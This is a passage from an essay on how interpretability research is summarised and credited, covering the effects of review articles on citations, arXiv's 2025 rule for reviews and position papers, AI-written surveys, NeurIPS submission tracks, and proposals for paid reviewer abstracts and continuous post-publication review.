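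*Understanding AI from the Inside* restores much more of the history, starting with a 1969 analysis of what simple networks could and could not compute. It covers Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on distributed representations and a 1991 study in which Jeffrey Elman tracked a network's internal state as it read a sentence word by word. It also gives substantial space to the language-processing work of 2015 to 2019, and compares today's search for circuits with attempts in the 1990s to extract simple rule-following machines from trained networks. This breadth may be partly due to Naomi Saphra, a co-author who had complained in 2024 that newcomers were forgetting this history. The main diagram uses colour to separate formally published papers from work that has not been peer reviewed, which is useful in a field where an influential result may be a blog post.

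A review also preserves judgements that soon go out of date. In 2024 Bereska and Gavves classified sparse autoencoders as a comprehensive method and most other observational techniques as partial. Within a year, Sharkey and colleagues had listed many problems with the method. In one test, researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The 2024 review reflects what researchers hoped for at the time, so anyone who still learns the subject from it will get an outdated view of the method.

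Review articles also introduce errors. Bereska and Gavves correctly explain in their text which direction of activation patching to use when either of two components would be enough, but their diagram's caption gives the opposite direction. The slip is small, but people who read a review in place of the original papers are the least likely to notice it.

### Four paradigms in later papers

Bereska and Gavves's four paradigms have spread to other surveys. In July 2024, *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of interpretability in language processing, named their review among about a dozen that had inspired its classification. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists their review among those it builds on, and the four rows in its table of methods have nearly the same labels as the paradigms.

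*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) borrows the classification most directly. It studies whether an irrelevant number in a prompt biases a language model's estimates. It lists the four paradigms, credits them to Bereska and Gavves, and places itself in the first two. It compares the model's answers with and without the number, which is behavioural, and calculates how much the number contributed, which is attributional. The classification lets the researchers say briefly that they are making no claim about what happens inside the model.

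The same passage also shows how papers can cite a review instead of the original work. Bereska and Gavves cite 17 works in describing the four paradigms, including the original papers on several standard attribution methods. The corresponding passage in *Anchors in the Machine* cites only the review. A psychology-style experiment doesn't need to list all 17, and the researchers might not have cited them even without the review. Still, if many papers do the same, the people who invented the methods will get less credit for them.

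Surveys can also take diagrams from other reviews. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, illustrates an induction circuit with a figure it credits to a review by Rai and colleagues. Elhage and colleagues had described the circuit in 2021, so a reader who follows the figure's credit reaches the review before the 2021 description.

These single cases can't show how common the practice is. A review's total citations wouldn't show it either, since many may add to citations of the original papers rather than replace them. A better test would be to take papers published since 2024 that mention induction heads and count how many cite only a review. Researchers could also apply McMahan and McFarland's model to a database that includes preprints, although interpretability may not yet have enough years of data.

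### What readers gain and lose

McMahan and McFarland compare a review to a subway map, which is useful because it leaves out most of the city. This is a good defence of reviews, because a reader who needs to know where a method fits is better off with four paradigms than with 17 papers. A reviewed subject may also attract more attention overall, even as most of its individual papers lose some. Completeness therefore has a drawback. *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves out much less than its predecessors, and few people will read all of it. Its readers will choose for themselves what to read, probably knowing less than the reviewers did.

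A paper whose result has become common knowledge has succeeded, and citing a review for it wastes nobody's time. But the researchers who wrote it still lose citations, and hiring committees count citations and have no way to add back the ones that went to a review. Olah and Carter complained that explainers get too little credit for making other people's work understandable. In the journals McMahan and McFarland studied, explainers do get credit, and part of it comes from the people whose work they explain. But those explainers were already eminent enough to be invited to write reviews, so the finding gives an unknown researcher little reason to expect credit for a good survey.

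## Publication rules for reviews and explanations at arXiv and machine-learning venues

A survey earns no citations until people can find it, and machine-learning researchers mostly look on arXiv, where authors post papers before peer review. Authors could usually post a finished survey there within days until 31 October 2025, when arXiv's computer-science section began requiring proof that a journal or conference had already accepted it. The same rule applies to position papers, which argue for a view about a field. It partly closes a route similar to the self-publication that Distill's editors had recommended.

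### What arXiv requires, and why

arXiv's announcement, *Attention Authors*, tells authors of reviews and position papers to "complete successful peer review" before they submit. They have to attach evidence, and arXiv will probably reject a paper that arrives without it. Acceptance at a workshop is generally not enough, because arXiv considers workshop review less rigorous than the traditional kind.

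arXiv's stated reason was the volume of submissions. 404 Media quoted arXiv as saying it received "hundreds of review articles every month", many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". Language models had made papers quick to write, especially papers with no new results. According to The Decoder, arXiv wanted its volunteer moderators to spend their time on research papers. arXiv cannot check quality in depth, so it now relies on the judgement of journals and conferences.

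arXiv described this as enforcing an existing policy. Reviews and position papers had never been on its list of accepted content, it said, and moderators had let some in at their discretion. The older text of *Policies for specific content types* bears this out better for position papers than for reviews. It names opinion pieces among the things arXiv typically refuses, along with slides, course projects and proposals for future research, but it does not name review articles there. Either way, authors who used to get their surveys posted no longer could.

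### Were reviews the problem?

arXiv gave no figures on how many reviews AI had written, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tried to supply them. They used a language model to sort papers into reviews (including position papers) and everything else, then ran two detectors of AI-written text on the titles and abstracts. One detector, Pangram, gave these estimates for computer-science papers in 2025:

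| | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on arXiv | 12,000 | 141,000 |
| Share flagged as AI-written | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| AI-written papers | 4,783 | 26,801 |

The figures in the rows are slightly inconsistent (12,000 × 43.3% is about 5,200), but whichever are used, there are roughly six AI-written research papers for each AI-written review. Even if arXiv had rejected every review, about 85% of the AI-written papers would have remained.

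Calling papers with flagged abstracts "written" by a model may overstate its role. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 such papers, it flagged only 58% of them, so many authors may have used a model mainly for the abstract. Their other detector flagged 13.1% of reviews from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed or had caught on, compared with 1.9% of other papers. Its false-positive rate was evidently higher for reviews, and the team had to correct for this.

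Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way of saving moderators' time. That goes a bit far, because arXiv exists to distribute research papers and cannot refuse them just because there are many, whereas it can refuse reviews and still serve most of its purpose. Their data also cover only papers that arXiv posted. They asked for data on submissions but did not get it, so nobody outside arXiv can say how many poor reviews moderators were already rejecting.

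Their better objection is that the rule affects fields very unevenly. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of the Computers and Society category but 2.4% of Computer Vision. Among research topics with at least 100 papers, "safety research" had the highest share, at 59.7%. These figures are upper limits on what arXiv would exclude, because some papers will be accepted somewhere and posted later, though the paper describes them as the proportions arXiv would "censor". The rule affects interpretability researchers, who mostly use the categories for machine learning (5.7%) and language processing (9.4%), less than people who study AI's effects on society.

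### Early-career authors

arXiv's moderators have never treated all authors alike. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explains that an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern, while "new authors get a closer look". According to 404 Media, moderators previously accepted reviews that were of academic interest and came from known researchers. Requiring proof of acceptance is arguably fairer, since a student can obtain the same proof as a professor.

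The delay hurts the student more, though, because a student applying for jobs needs strangers to find the survey and may not have months to wait, while a well-known researcher can email it to colleagues or post it on a website people already read. Universities can help a little. For example, the Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by offering Stanford authors an immediate permanent identifier for their reviews, but authors without an institution don't have that option. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped letting new authors qualify to submit with an institutional email address alone.

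Junior researchers may also benefit as readers. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, argue that newcomers have the most trouble telling a trustworthy survey from a poor one. A beginner may spend a week on a bad survey that an expert can dismiss in a minute. The title compares the flood of surveys to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by overloading it with requests.

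### What happened in 2026

The rule did not stop the surge in submissions to arXiv. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier and 9,869 in September 2016. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

These totals are very weak evidence of whether the rule worked on reviews. Computer-science reviews came to 12,000 a year, or about 1,000 a month, so removing all of them would have offset about a twentieth of the growth since 2024. There seems to be no public count of the reviews arXiv has turned away, or of those later resubmitted with proof of acceptance.

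arXiv has since added rules that apply to all papers. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output, such as invented references or a leftover offer to revise the text. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that, after the year is up, anything these authors submit must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. In effect, arXiv treats a returning offender's research papers the way it treats everybody's computer-science surveys. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, doubted that staff could judge thousands of such cases and hear the appeals.

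On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv works out better practices. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that submissions still rose again in October, to about 42,000.

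The limit of two surveys a month can affect distillers even though few people write more than that. Avasthi (2026), a critic of both rules, notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit. If a moderator classifies an explainer as a review, its author has used half the month's allowance.

### Interpretability's surveys under the rule

The field's two best-known surveys both appeared on arXiv before a journal published them. Bereska and Gavves posted their review in April 2024, and Sharkey and colleagues posted *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) published each one late in the summer of the year it was posted. Under arXiv's present rule, the first would have appeared there about four months later than it did, and the second seven or eight months later.

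A four-month delay would have mattered in 2024, because another survey was already using Bereska and Gavves's classification by July. The review would still have been public, since TMLR posts submissions anonymously while reviewers assess them. But fewer people look there, and readers could not have credited Bereska and Gavves while the submission was anonymous.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's "Mechanistic?" might have fared worse. It has no experiments and appeared in the proceedings of the BlackboxNLP workshop. If an arXiv moderator had classed it as a review or position paper, its acceptance at the workshop would probably not have counted. BlackboxNLP's reviewers specialize in the paper's subject, and they may well have been better judges of it than a general conference's reviewers. A rule that ranks all workshops below all conferences works badly for small fields whose experts meet at workshops.

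arXiv's rule on reviews would not have affected most of the other explanations in interpretability. Wu and colleagues' reconciliation of two papers counts as research because they trained networks and proved results about them. *Toy Models of Superposition* reported new experiments. Nanda's glossary and ARENA's exercises were never meant for arXiv. People have also kept writing surveys, including two of the field's largest, both from 2026.

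The rule gives authors a reason to present explanations as something else. A contact at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that the first filter uses only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides on the papers it flags. An author with a good explanation and one small new measurement would therefore benefit from putting the measurement in the abstract. Such a paper would be a milder version of the proxy papers that Distill's editors complained about.

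### What NeurIPS accepts

Since arXiv now depends on other people's peer review, it matters what journals and conferences will accept. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors in its main track to choose a contribution type. NeurIPS lists five for 2026:

- General, which it expects most papers to choose.
- Theory, for analysis and proofs.
- Use-Inspired, for work shaped by a specific real-world need.
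- Concept & Feasibility, for a very original idea that one paper cannot fully test.
- Negative Results, for understanding why something fails or cannot be done.

None of these is for exposition. Concept & Feasibility comes closest to what the 2008 statement asked for, since a paper can succeed there for its idea, but NeurIPS expects high originality in that category. An author with a better way to understand an old idea has to submit under General or Theory and hope that reviewers accept the new view as a research result.

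In its *Call For Papers 2026*, NeurIPS asks for "new and original research" but also encourages "in-depth analysis of existing methods that provide new insights" into their limitations or behaviour. "A Mathematical Framework" could have met that criterion by explaining why one-layer models make strange errors. A paper with only the rewritten equations would have had a harder time, although many later researchers have used them.

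The NeurIPS position track expressly excludes literature reviews. A paper must state its position in the title and have a central claim that the authors can summarise in fewer than three sentences. They may support it with a "synthesis of literature", so a survey can serve as evidence for an argument. One of the conference's examples is a 2024 paper on Bayesian deep learning, a way of building networks that track their own uncertainty. NeurIPS says the paper is close to a review, but considers it a position paper because it takes "a clear normative stance on the field's future direction".

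Olah and Carter's essay would have suited this track well, since it argues that a field should change what it rewards. Bereska and Gavves's review would not have, because it lacks a thesis. Adding one might have improved it, but readers who need an overview of a field are often better served by a writer who isn't trying to win an argument.

Conference schedules lengthen the delay caused by arXiv's requirement. Authors had to submit position papers to NeurIPS by 6 May 2026 and heard the outcome on 24 September, 141 days later. If next year's dates are similar, someone who finished a position paper in June 2026 and wanted to publish it at NeurIPS would have to wait about fifteen months before posting it on arXiv. Few people would wait that long, because other venues have other deadlines, but each rejection adds months.

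For an author with a finished manuscript, the rules come to roughly this:

| What the author has written | NeurIPS 2026 | arXiv computer science |
|---|---|---|
| A survey of existing work | No suitable type; excluded from the position track | After a journal or conference accepts it |
| A survey that argues for a change of direction | Position track | After a journal or conference accepts it |
| An explanation that gives new insight into an existing method | Main track | At once, if moderators see it as research |
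| A clearer explanation of a known idea | No suitable type | Depends on whether moderators class it as a review |

### Journals, blog posts and workshops

TMLR is the natural venue for a survey. Its reviewers judge whether clear and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They don't have to assess novelty or importance, the grounds on which reviewers most easily dismiss an explanation. The journal also awards a certification for surveys and accepts submissions year-round. A survey that passes review there also meets arXiv's peer-review requirement.

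The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has run a blog post track since 2022, and it is the most like Distill of these venues. The track has invited posts that review past work, develop new intuitions about it or point out its shortcomings, and its web template is descended from Distill's. The organisers have told authors not to use posts to advertise their own earlier papers. Distill had no such rule, so ICLR's track is a better test of whether people will explain other people's work. Authors get peer review and a place at a major conference. It is less clear whether a hiring committee would count a blog post as a paper, or whether arXiv would accept one as proof of peer review.

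Interpretability workshops have been the most welcoming to distillations. The mechanistic interpretability workshop at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning invited coding tutorials and distillations of important but badly explained concepts, and gave ARENA's materials and "A Mathematical Framework" as examples. This call closely matches what Olah and Carter wanted. But workshop papers usually carry less weight than conference papers, and arXiv's rule widens the gap by generally disregarding workshop acceptance.

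A journal dedicated to alignment research, which would pay reviewers to write public summaries, is also planned.

### How good are AI-written surveys?

arXiv's case rests partly on the low quality of AI-written reviews. Lin and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to document it, in a position paper that NeurIPS published in its 2025 position track. They collected 10,063 computer-science papers from 2020 to 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey" or "overview". The yearly number rose throughout and accelerated around 2022 and 2023. So did the number of people submitting more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. On one popular subject, a standard for connecting language models to other software, they saw more than five reviews within about a month.

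They also report that many of the suspect surveys copied an existing classification, in some cases from Wikipedia. Several surveys on vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, divided the subject into nearly the same sections. They cite other researchers who found that AI-written surveys missed influential papers, gave too much space to obscure ones and sometimes listed references that did not exist.

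The evidence is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. Lin and colleagues sampled ten recent surveys on one topic, found that any two shared about 60 to 70% of their references, and suggested that this overlap may point to a common AI source. But good human surveys of a narrow topic should also cite many of the same papers, and the study had no comparison group to show how much overlap to expect. Lin and colleagues also used an automatic detector to identify AI-written text, and Elazar and Antoniak's experience shows how easily a detector can mistake ordinary review prose for AI writing.

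Invented references are easier to confirm, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Zhao and colleagues, including arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025, according to Times Higher Education. The count covers all kinds of papers, so it shows that many authors did not check their references, but it doesn't show whether surveys were worse than other papers.

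All of this describes what people posted up to 2025, often in a hurry and with models much weaker than those of late 2026. It is good evidence about careless authors, but not about what a current model can write when a competent person directs it and checks the result.

### Asking a model instead

Even if AI-written surveys were accurate, another argument against posting them is that readers could generate their own. A reader who wants an overview of sparse autoencoders can ask a model for one at the right level, then ask about whatever is still unclear. A model can also write one version for Thurston's topologists and another for his analysts, whereas a written explainer can suit only one of them. On this view, arXiv loses very little by refusing AI-written surveys, and models now do part of the human distiller's job.

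Human-written explanations have probably lost the value that came from clearer prose, since they save readers less time if a model can already explain the original paper well. Olah and Carter's other argument, that explaining ideas can transform them, is largely unaffected. A model asked to explain attention in 2020 would most likely have used queries, keys and values, because that was how people wrote about it. Since 2021, models have been able to use the residual stream and the split into QK and OV circuits, because Elhage and colleagues worked those out and published them. A model could invent the next useful abstraction, but somebody still has to publish it before everyone else's explanations can improve.

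Readers who ask a model questions also need to know what to ask, whereas a good distiller corrects mistakes without being asked. For example, someone who learned the wrong origin of activation patching from Nanda's glossary would have had no reason to doubt it, and a model trained on the same glossary might have repeated the error.

There is a more general worry about relying on models to sum up a field. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) sets out a mathematical model in which a share *s* of papers simply repeat an AI's answer to some question, while the rest check carefully and are right with probability *q*. Reviewers accept a paper that disagrees with the AI with probability *r*. If the AI is wrong, a summary that follows the majority of available papers will still be right as long as

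*s* < 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*))

If 30 of 100 papers repeat the AI's mistake and 90% of the other 70, which are careful, are right (*q* = 0.9), then 63 papers are right and 37 are wrong, and a summary of all of them gets the correct answer. If reviewers reject half of the papers that disagree with the AI, only about 32 correct papers remain alongside the 37 wrong ones, and the summary repeats the mistake. With these rejections, the summary is correct only if fewer than about 26% of the original papers copy the AI's mistake, compared with about 44% without them.

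*AI-Augmented Research* argues that arXiv's 2025 rule brings the biases of peer review into an archive that was valuable for being unfiltered. The criticism is only partly fair, because the rule doesn't apply to research papers, which contain most of the evidence. It is stronger for position papers, which are often written to disagree with the majority. If the rule had applied in 2023, a position paper arguing that sparse autoencoders were a mistake would have had to convince reviewers who were building them.

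Human distillers still have their clearest advantage in checking, and the arithmetic is the same as for interpretive labor. Suppose a survey has 200 references, and it takes three minutes to confirm that each one exists and supports its claim. An author can do this once in ten hours. If 500 readers each ask a model for a private survey instead and check it properly, they spend 5,000 hours in total. In practice they won't check, and each will have a survey with slightly different errors that nobody else can see or correct. A second model could do much of the checking, and as models improve that may be good enough. But a published survey has one text that everyone can criticise and a named author who is responsible for it.

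Lin and colleagues propose "Dynamic Live Surveys", shared documents that software updates and experts curate, with a record of every change. NeurIPS is stricter about its position track, where authors may use AI in their research, but in the paper itself only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Avasthi's post attacking arXiv's rules would have broken that rule. Avasthi explains at the start that it began as a rant to Claude, which organised the complaints into a draft that Avasthi revised after arguing with it.

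## Paid reviewer summaries and continuous reviewing: two proposals of 2026

Peer reviewers already do much of a distiller's work. To judge a paper, a reviewer has to understand it, find its weak points and work out what it adds to earlier research. The public usually learns only that the journal accepted the paper.

Two proposals from 2026 would get more of this work published and reward the people who do it. A new journal for AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) plans to pay reviewers to write public summaries. Lan and colleagues, whose position paper opens with the dispute over group multiplication, call for a shared platform where researchers would keep reviewing interpretability papers after publication.

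### What a reviewer abstract contains

In April 2026 the founders of the Alignment Journal announced that each accepted paper would appear with two abstracts, one by its authors and one by a reviewer. They thought it wasteful that a confidential review, which takes hours of expert time, is "compressed to a single bit". They did not think publishing the whole discussion would solve this, because people are less honest in public and readers would have to read through disagreements that the participants later settled.

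A reviewer abstract should help readers decide whether to read the paper. It summarises the paper, relates it to earlier work and identifies who would benefit from reading it. It also sets out the paper's strengths, weaknesses, caveats and implications. The founders' instructions for a trial suggested 150 to 500 words and asked reviewers to avoid an overall verdict. A reviewer who finds a weakness should describe it so that readers can judge it for themselves.

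The editor chooses one reviewer to write the abstract, and that reviewer can reuse anything from the review discussion, including the authors' own words. The authors don't have to endorse the abstract, but they can ask for changes and can withdraw the paper if the reviewer and editor refuse. The threat of withdrawal may lead the reviewer to soften some criticism, but authors who withdraw lose a publication, so they have good reason to compromise.

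Any of the paper's reviewers can sign the abstract by name, or anonymously if the editor agrees. In a later post, the Alignment Journal team doubted that a new journal's badges for good reviewers would carry much weight and expected signed abstracts to carry more. The team had also considered asking editors to write the abstracts, since an editor might be more neutral, but decided against it because the journal's editors are unpaid and know each paper less well than its reviewers do.

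### The ODYSSEY trial

The founders tried the idea on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference in the ILIAD series. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract. Payments came to about $850 per paper. The founders had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but there was very little conflict.

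One of the published abstracts, by Rif A. Saurous, covers Aryeh Brill's "A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence". In the paper's original abstract, Brill reports that general capabilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale". Saurous explains that Brill imagines a model with a fixed capacity, which can go to circuits that each serve one task or to circuits that take up more capacity but help with every task. Below a certain size, it is best to use all the capacity for single-task circuits, but above that size, a large share suddenly goes to the general ones.

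Saurous then lists the paper's limits. Nothing in Brill's model learns, because the mathematics only finds the best way to divide capacity and leaves out training, data and computing power. The paper has a lot of algebra for the intuition it provides and doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once. It is also unclear how far to believe the model. This list is useful interpretive labor, because someone who read only that capabilities "emerge abruptly" might wrongly picture a system suddenly improving during training.

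Reviewers can also write things that authors rarely would. An anonymous reviewer described a result by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. (Aaronson, who signed the 2008 statement on conceptual contributions, is also on the new journal's advisory board.) The reviewers in the other two published examples signed their names. Signing earns a reviewer credit but may make it riskier to be blunt about a senior colleague's work. Three examples picked by the founders to illustrate the idea can't show how common that problem is.

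The trial shows that reviewers can write good abstracts and that authors will accept them, but it provides much less evidence about the payments. When the founders described the trial in April, they had not yet paid the reviewers or surveyed them about the scheme. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but replied more slowly after the conference. This might mean that the journal should also pay for the follow-up discussion, but the conference deadline could explain the difference equally well.

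Most reviewer abstracts will probably do more to reduce noise, the form of research debt that makes it hard to choose what to read, than to improve the explanation of an idea. They could still easily be worth the effort. If a reviewer who already understands a paper spends three hours on the abstract, and it saves each reader ten minutes, it takes 18 readers to make up the time, compared with 300 in the earlier estimate for a Distill article.

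### The pay scale

For the journal itself, the founders proposed higher rates, which they called a starting point. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices, and double that for an excellent review. There would be another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, this gives:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
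|---|---|---|
| Base pay: $100 + (20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | None | $500 |
| Early delivery | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | None | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable for reviewing. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add between 1.5% and 6% to that cost.

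Reviewers earn a flat $300 regardless of how well they write the abstract or how difficult the paper is, so their motivation to do it well has to come from signing it.

Paying by the page can also put authors who explain their work thoroughly at a disadvantage. Ten extra pages of explanation would add $200 to the cost of a standard review and $400 to that of an excellent one, even if they made the paper quicker to understand. The founders recognise that editors on a budget would favour short papers and think this can be appropriate, because long papers generally take longer to review. But a short paper in what Thurston called a "formidable" style may take even longer. The founders suggested that pay might also depend on difficulty, although their example scale doesn't include it.

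They list several other drawbacks:

- Reviewers may resent an editor's judgement of their work, or suspect that the journal pays more for positive reviews or for negative ones.
- Other academics may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money.
- Editors may pay their friends more.
- Some people cannot accept payment, including many government researchers and foreign students on education visas. The journal would let them direct the money to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

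Cheap AI reviews raise the question of what the $300 pays for. The Alignment Journal team describe an experiment at the AAAI-26 conference in which an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for less than a dollar each. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The AI reviews were weakest at judging novelty and significance, which matter a great deal in a reviewer abstract. Newer models may well be better at this, and the journal intends to let reviewers use them freely. A named reviewer would still be responsible for the judgement, and the $300 may come to pay mainly for that responsibility.

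### A journal that has opened but published nothing

The Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit papers in early September 2026 and opened submissions to everyone on 22 October, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced in *The Alignment Journal* (2026). By then it was calling the reviewer abstract a "review summary". Its website listed four papers under review that day and none published, so the only results so far are from ODYSSEY. One of the four, "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review", is a survey that focuses on the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. It had two of its three required reviewers, while two of the other papers had none.

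The Alignment Journal is unusually open to distillation. Its editors don't require strict novelty and will accept "insightful translational and synthesis work" if it is correct, improves understanding of intelligent systems, and is the most valuable thing for some alignment researchers to read now. They will reject "surveys without deep synthesis" before review. This policy resembles Olah and Carter's distinction between transforming an idea and tidying it, although editors still have to decide which surveys are deep enough.

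Most interpretability papers, however, fall outside the journal's scope and will never get a reviewer abstract from it. Editors will normally turn away papers that report what researchers found in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They want claims that would still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". "A Mathematical Framework" might qualify because its algebra applies to transformers in general, but a catalogue of the features in one model would not.

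The journal requires every submission to be on a preprint server such as arXiv, but it exempts types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow. The exemption also lets authors submit surveys, which arXiv's computer-science section doesn't post until they have been accepted elsewhere.

### Reviewing that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues are concerned with useful knowledge that never gets into a paper. Someone repeats an experiment, notices a flaw in one diagram or finds that a promising method fails, but the result is too small or too unoriginal to publish. It may remain in a blog comment, a social media thread or a message on a chat server, where newcomers are unlikely to find it and the owner may delete it. Language models may not have trained on it either.

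One of their examples is a well-known explanation of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. A researcher reported in a forum comment that a stricter test of the explanation recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone may have resolved the question since, but a reader of the original paper wouldn't know it had been raised.

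Their proposal has three parts:

1. A collaborative platform would hold critiques, replications, negative results and partial results, along with the code and data. Anyone could comment on a specific claim or diagram at any time, and other researchers could pick up unfinished work.
2. Researchers would turn lessons from the platform into shared guidelines. Somebody might propose that every study should use a certain test, and others would add evidence for or against it on the same page. Professional auditors could then consult the arguments as well as the rule.
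3. A tracking system would record which assumptions, experiments and other claims each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert people who follow it. AI agents would do much of the tracing, and humans would check it.

Wu and colleagues' check on the 53-hour clock, where the coset explanation could not apply, shows how a guideline might emerge. Someone could have posted that result without waiting for a full paper, then proposed the check as a general rule. The platform would have helped less with finding the structure that reconciled the two explanations, which took far more work than writing a comment.

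The tracking system comes closest to distillation, because a map of what a claim depends on also shows why people believe it. For example, a claim about what a sparse autoencoder has found could link to the hypothesis that features are directions, which could link in turn to the evidence about circles. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that these maps will never be complete and that researchers will disagree about them, so they would let people keep rival versions.

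### Working for a portfolio

Lan and colleagues recognise that what they call "cleaning work" currently brings little prestige and does little for a career. They propose public profiles that list a researcher's reviews, replications, negative results and corrections, similar to the GitHub pages programmers use to show employers their work. The platform would also credit everyone known to have contributed to a result that later became a paper. People could post anonymously, but their only rewards would then be the discussion itself and better tools for finding work that interests them.

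A portfolio helps only if employers care about it, and Lan and colleagues say it could serve as a résumé if this "becomes an acceptable standard". They point out that people already post careful critiques on LessWrong, so some will do the work without formal credit, but the platform must draw them away from a forum where they already have readers. It has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues hope to test interest with surveys and workshops.

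| | Alignment Journal | Lan and colleagues' platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains | One reviewer of each accepted paper | Anyone who wants to |
| What they explain | New papers in the journal | Any interpretability claim, old or new |
| Who pays | Donors, through the journal | Nobody |
| Record the explainer keeps | A signed abstract published with someone else's paper | A profile of reviews, replications and corrections |

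### Would they avoid Distill's problems?

Distill closed because its articles took too much effort and demanded rare skills, its volunteer editors burned out, and publishing there no longer seemed to earn authors much extra credit. The Alignment Journal founders called Distill's account of its closure "well taken" and promised to discuss the lessons in a later post. They have already decided against interactive articles, which they think would take a lot of effort for a modest benefit.

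Both proposals reduce the effort by asking for much shorter pieces. A reviewer abstract needs no programming or design, and a comment on the platform might take a few minutes. But few people will transform an idea in 500 words. Someone who wanted to spend 100 hours rethinking a subject could submit the result to the journal, but the journal pays reviewers, not authors. On the platform, the hard part would be combining hundreds of comments into a clear account, and nobody is assigned to do it.

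The journal's budget gives it less protection against burnout than one might expect, because its editors are unpaid and the people who burned out at Distill were editors. But the journal has staff to handle software and operations, and its editors will mainly moderate discussions, whereas Distill's editors spent tens of hours helping to rewrite articles. The platform would need moderators to deal with spam and settle disputes, and filters based on votes and verified expertise would handle only part of this.

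Favouritism could be a bigger problem for the journal than it was for Distill, because editors in a small field will decide which of their colleagues deserve double pay. A member of the advisory board can act as an ombudsman and hear complaints against senior and managing editors. The platform spreads this power among more people, but somebody still has to decide who counts as an expert.

Paying reviewers is the Alignment Journal's best answer to Distill's experience. A $300 payment is useful to a reviewer even if hiring committees don't value reviewer abstracts, whereas the platform's portfolios depend on institutions changing what they value, which Distill could not bring about. But the payments depend on continued donations. At $3,000 per paper, reviewing 100 papers a year would cost $300,000, and the main grant the journal has announced covers its first year.
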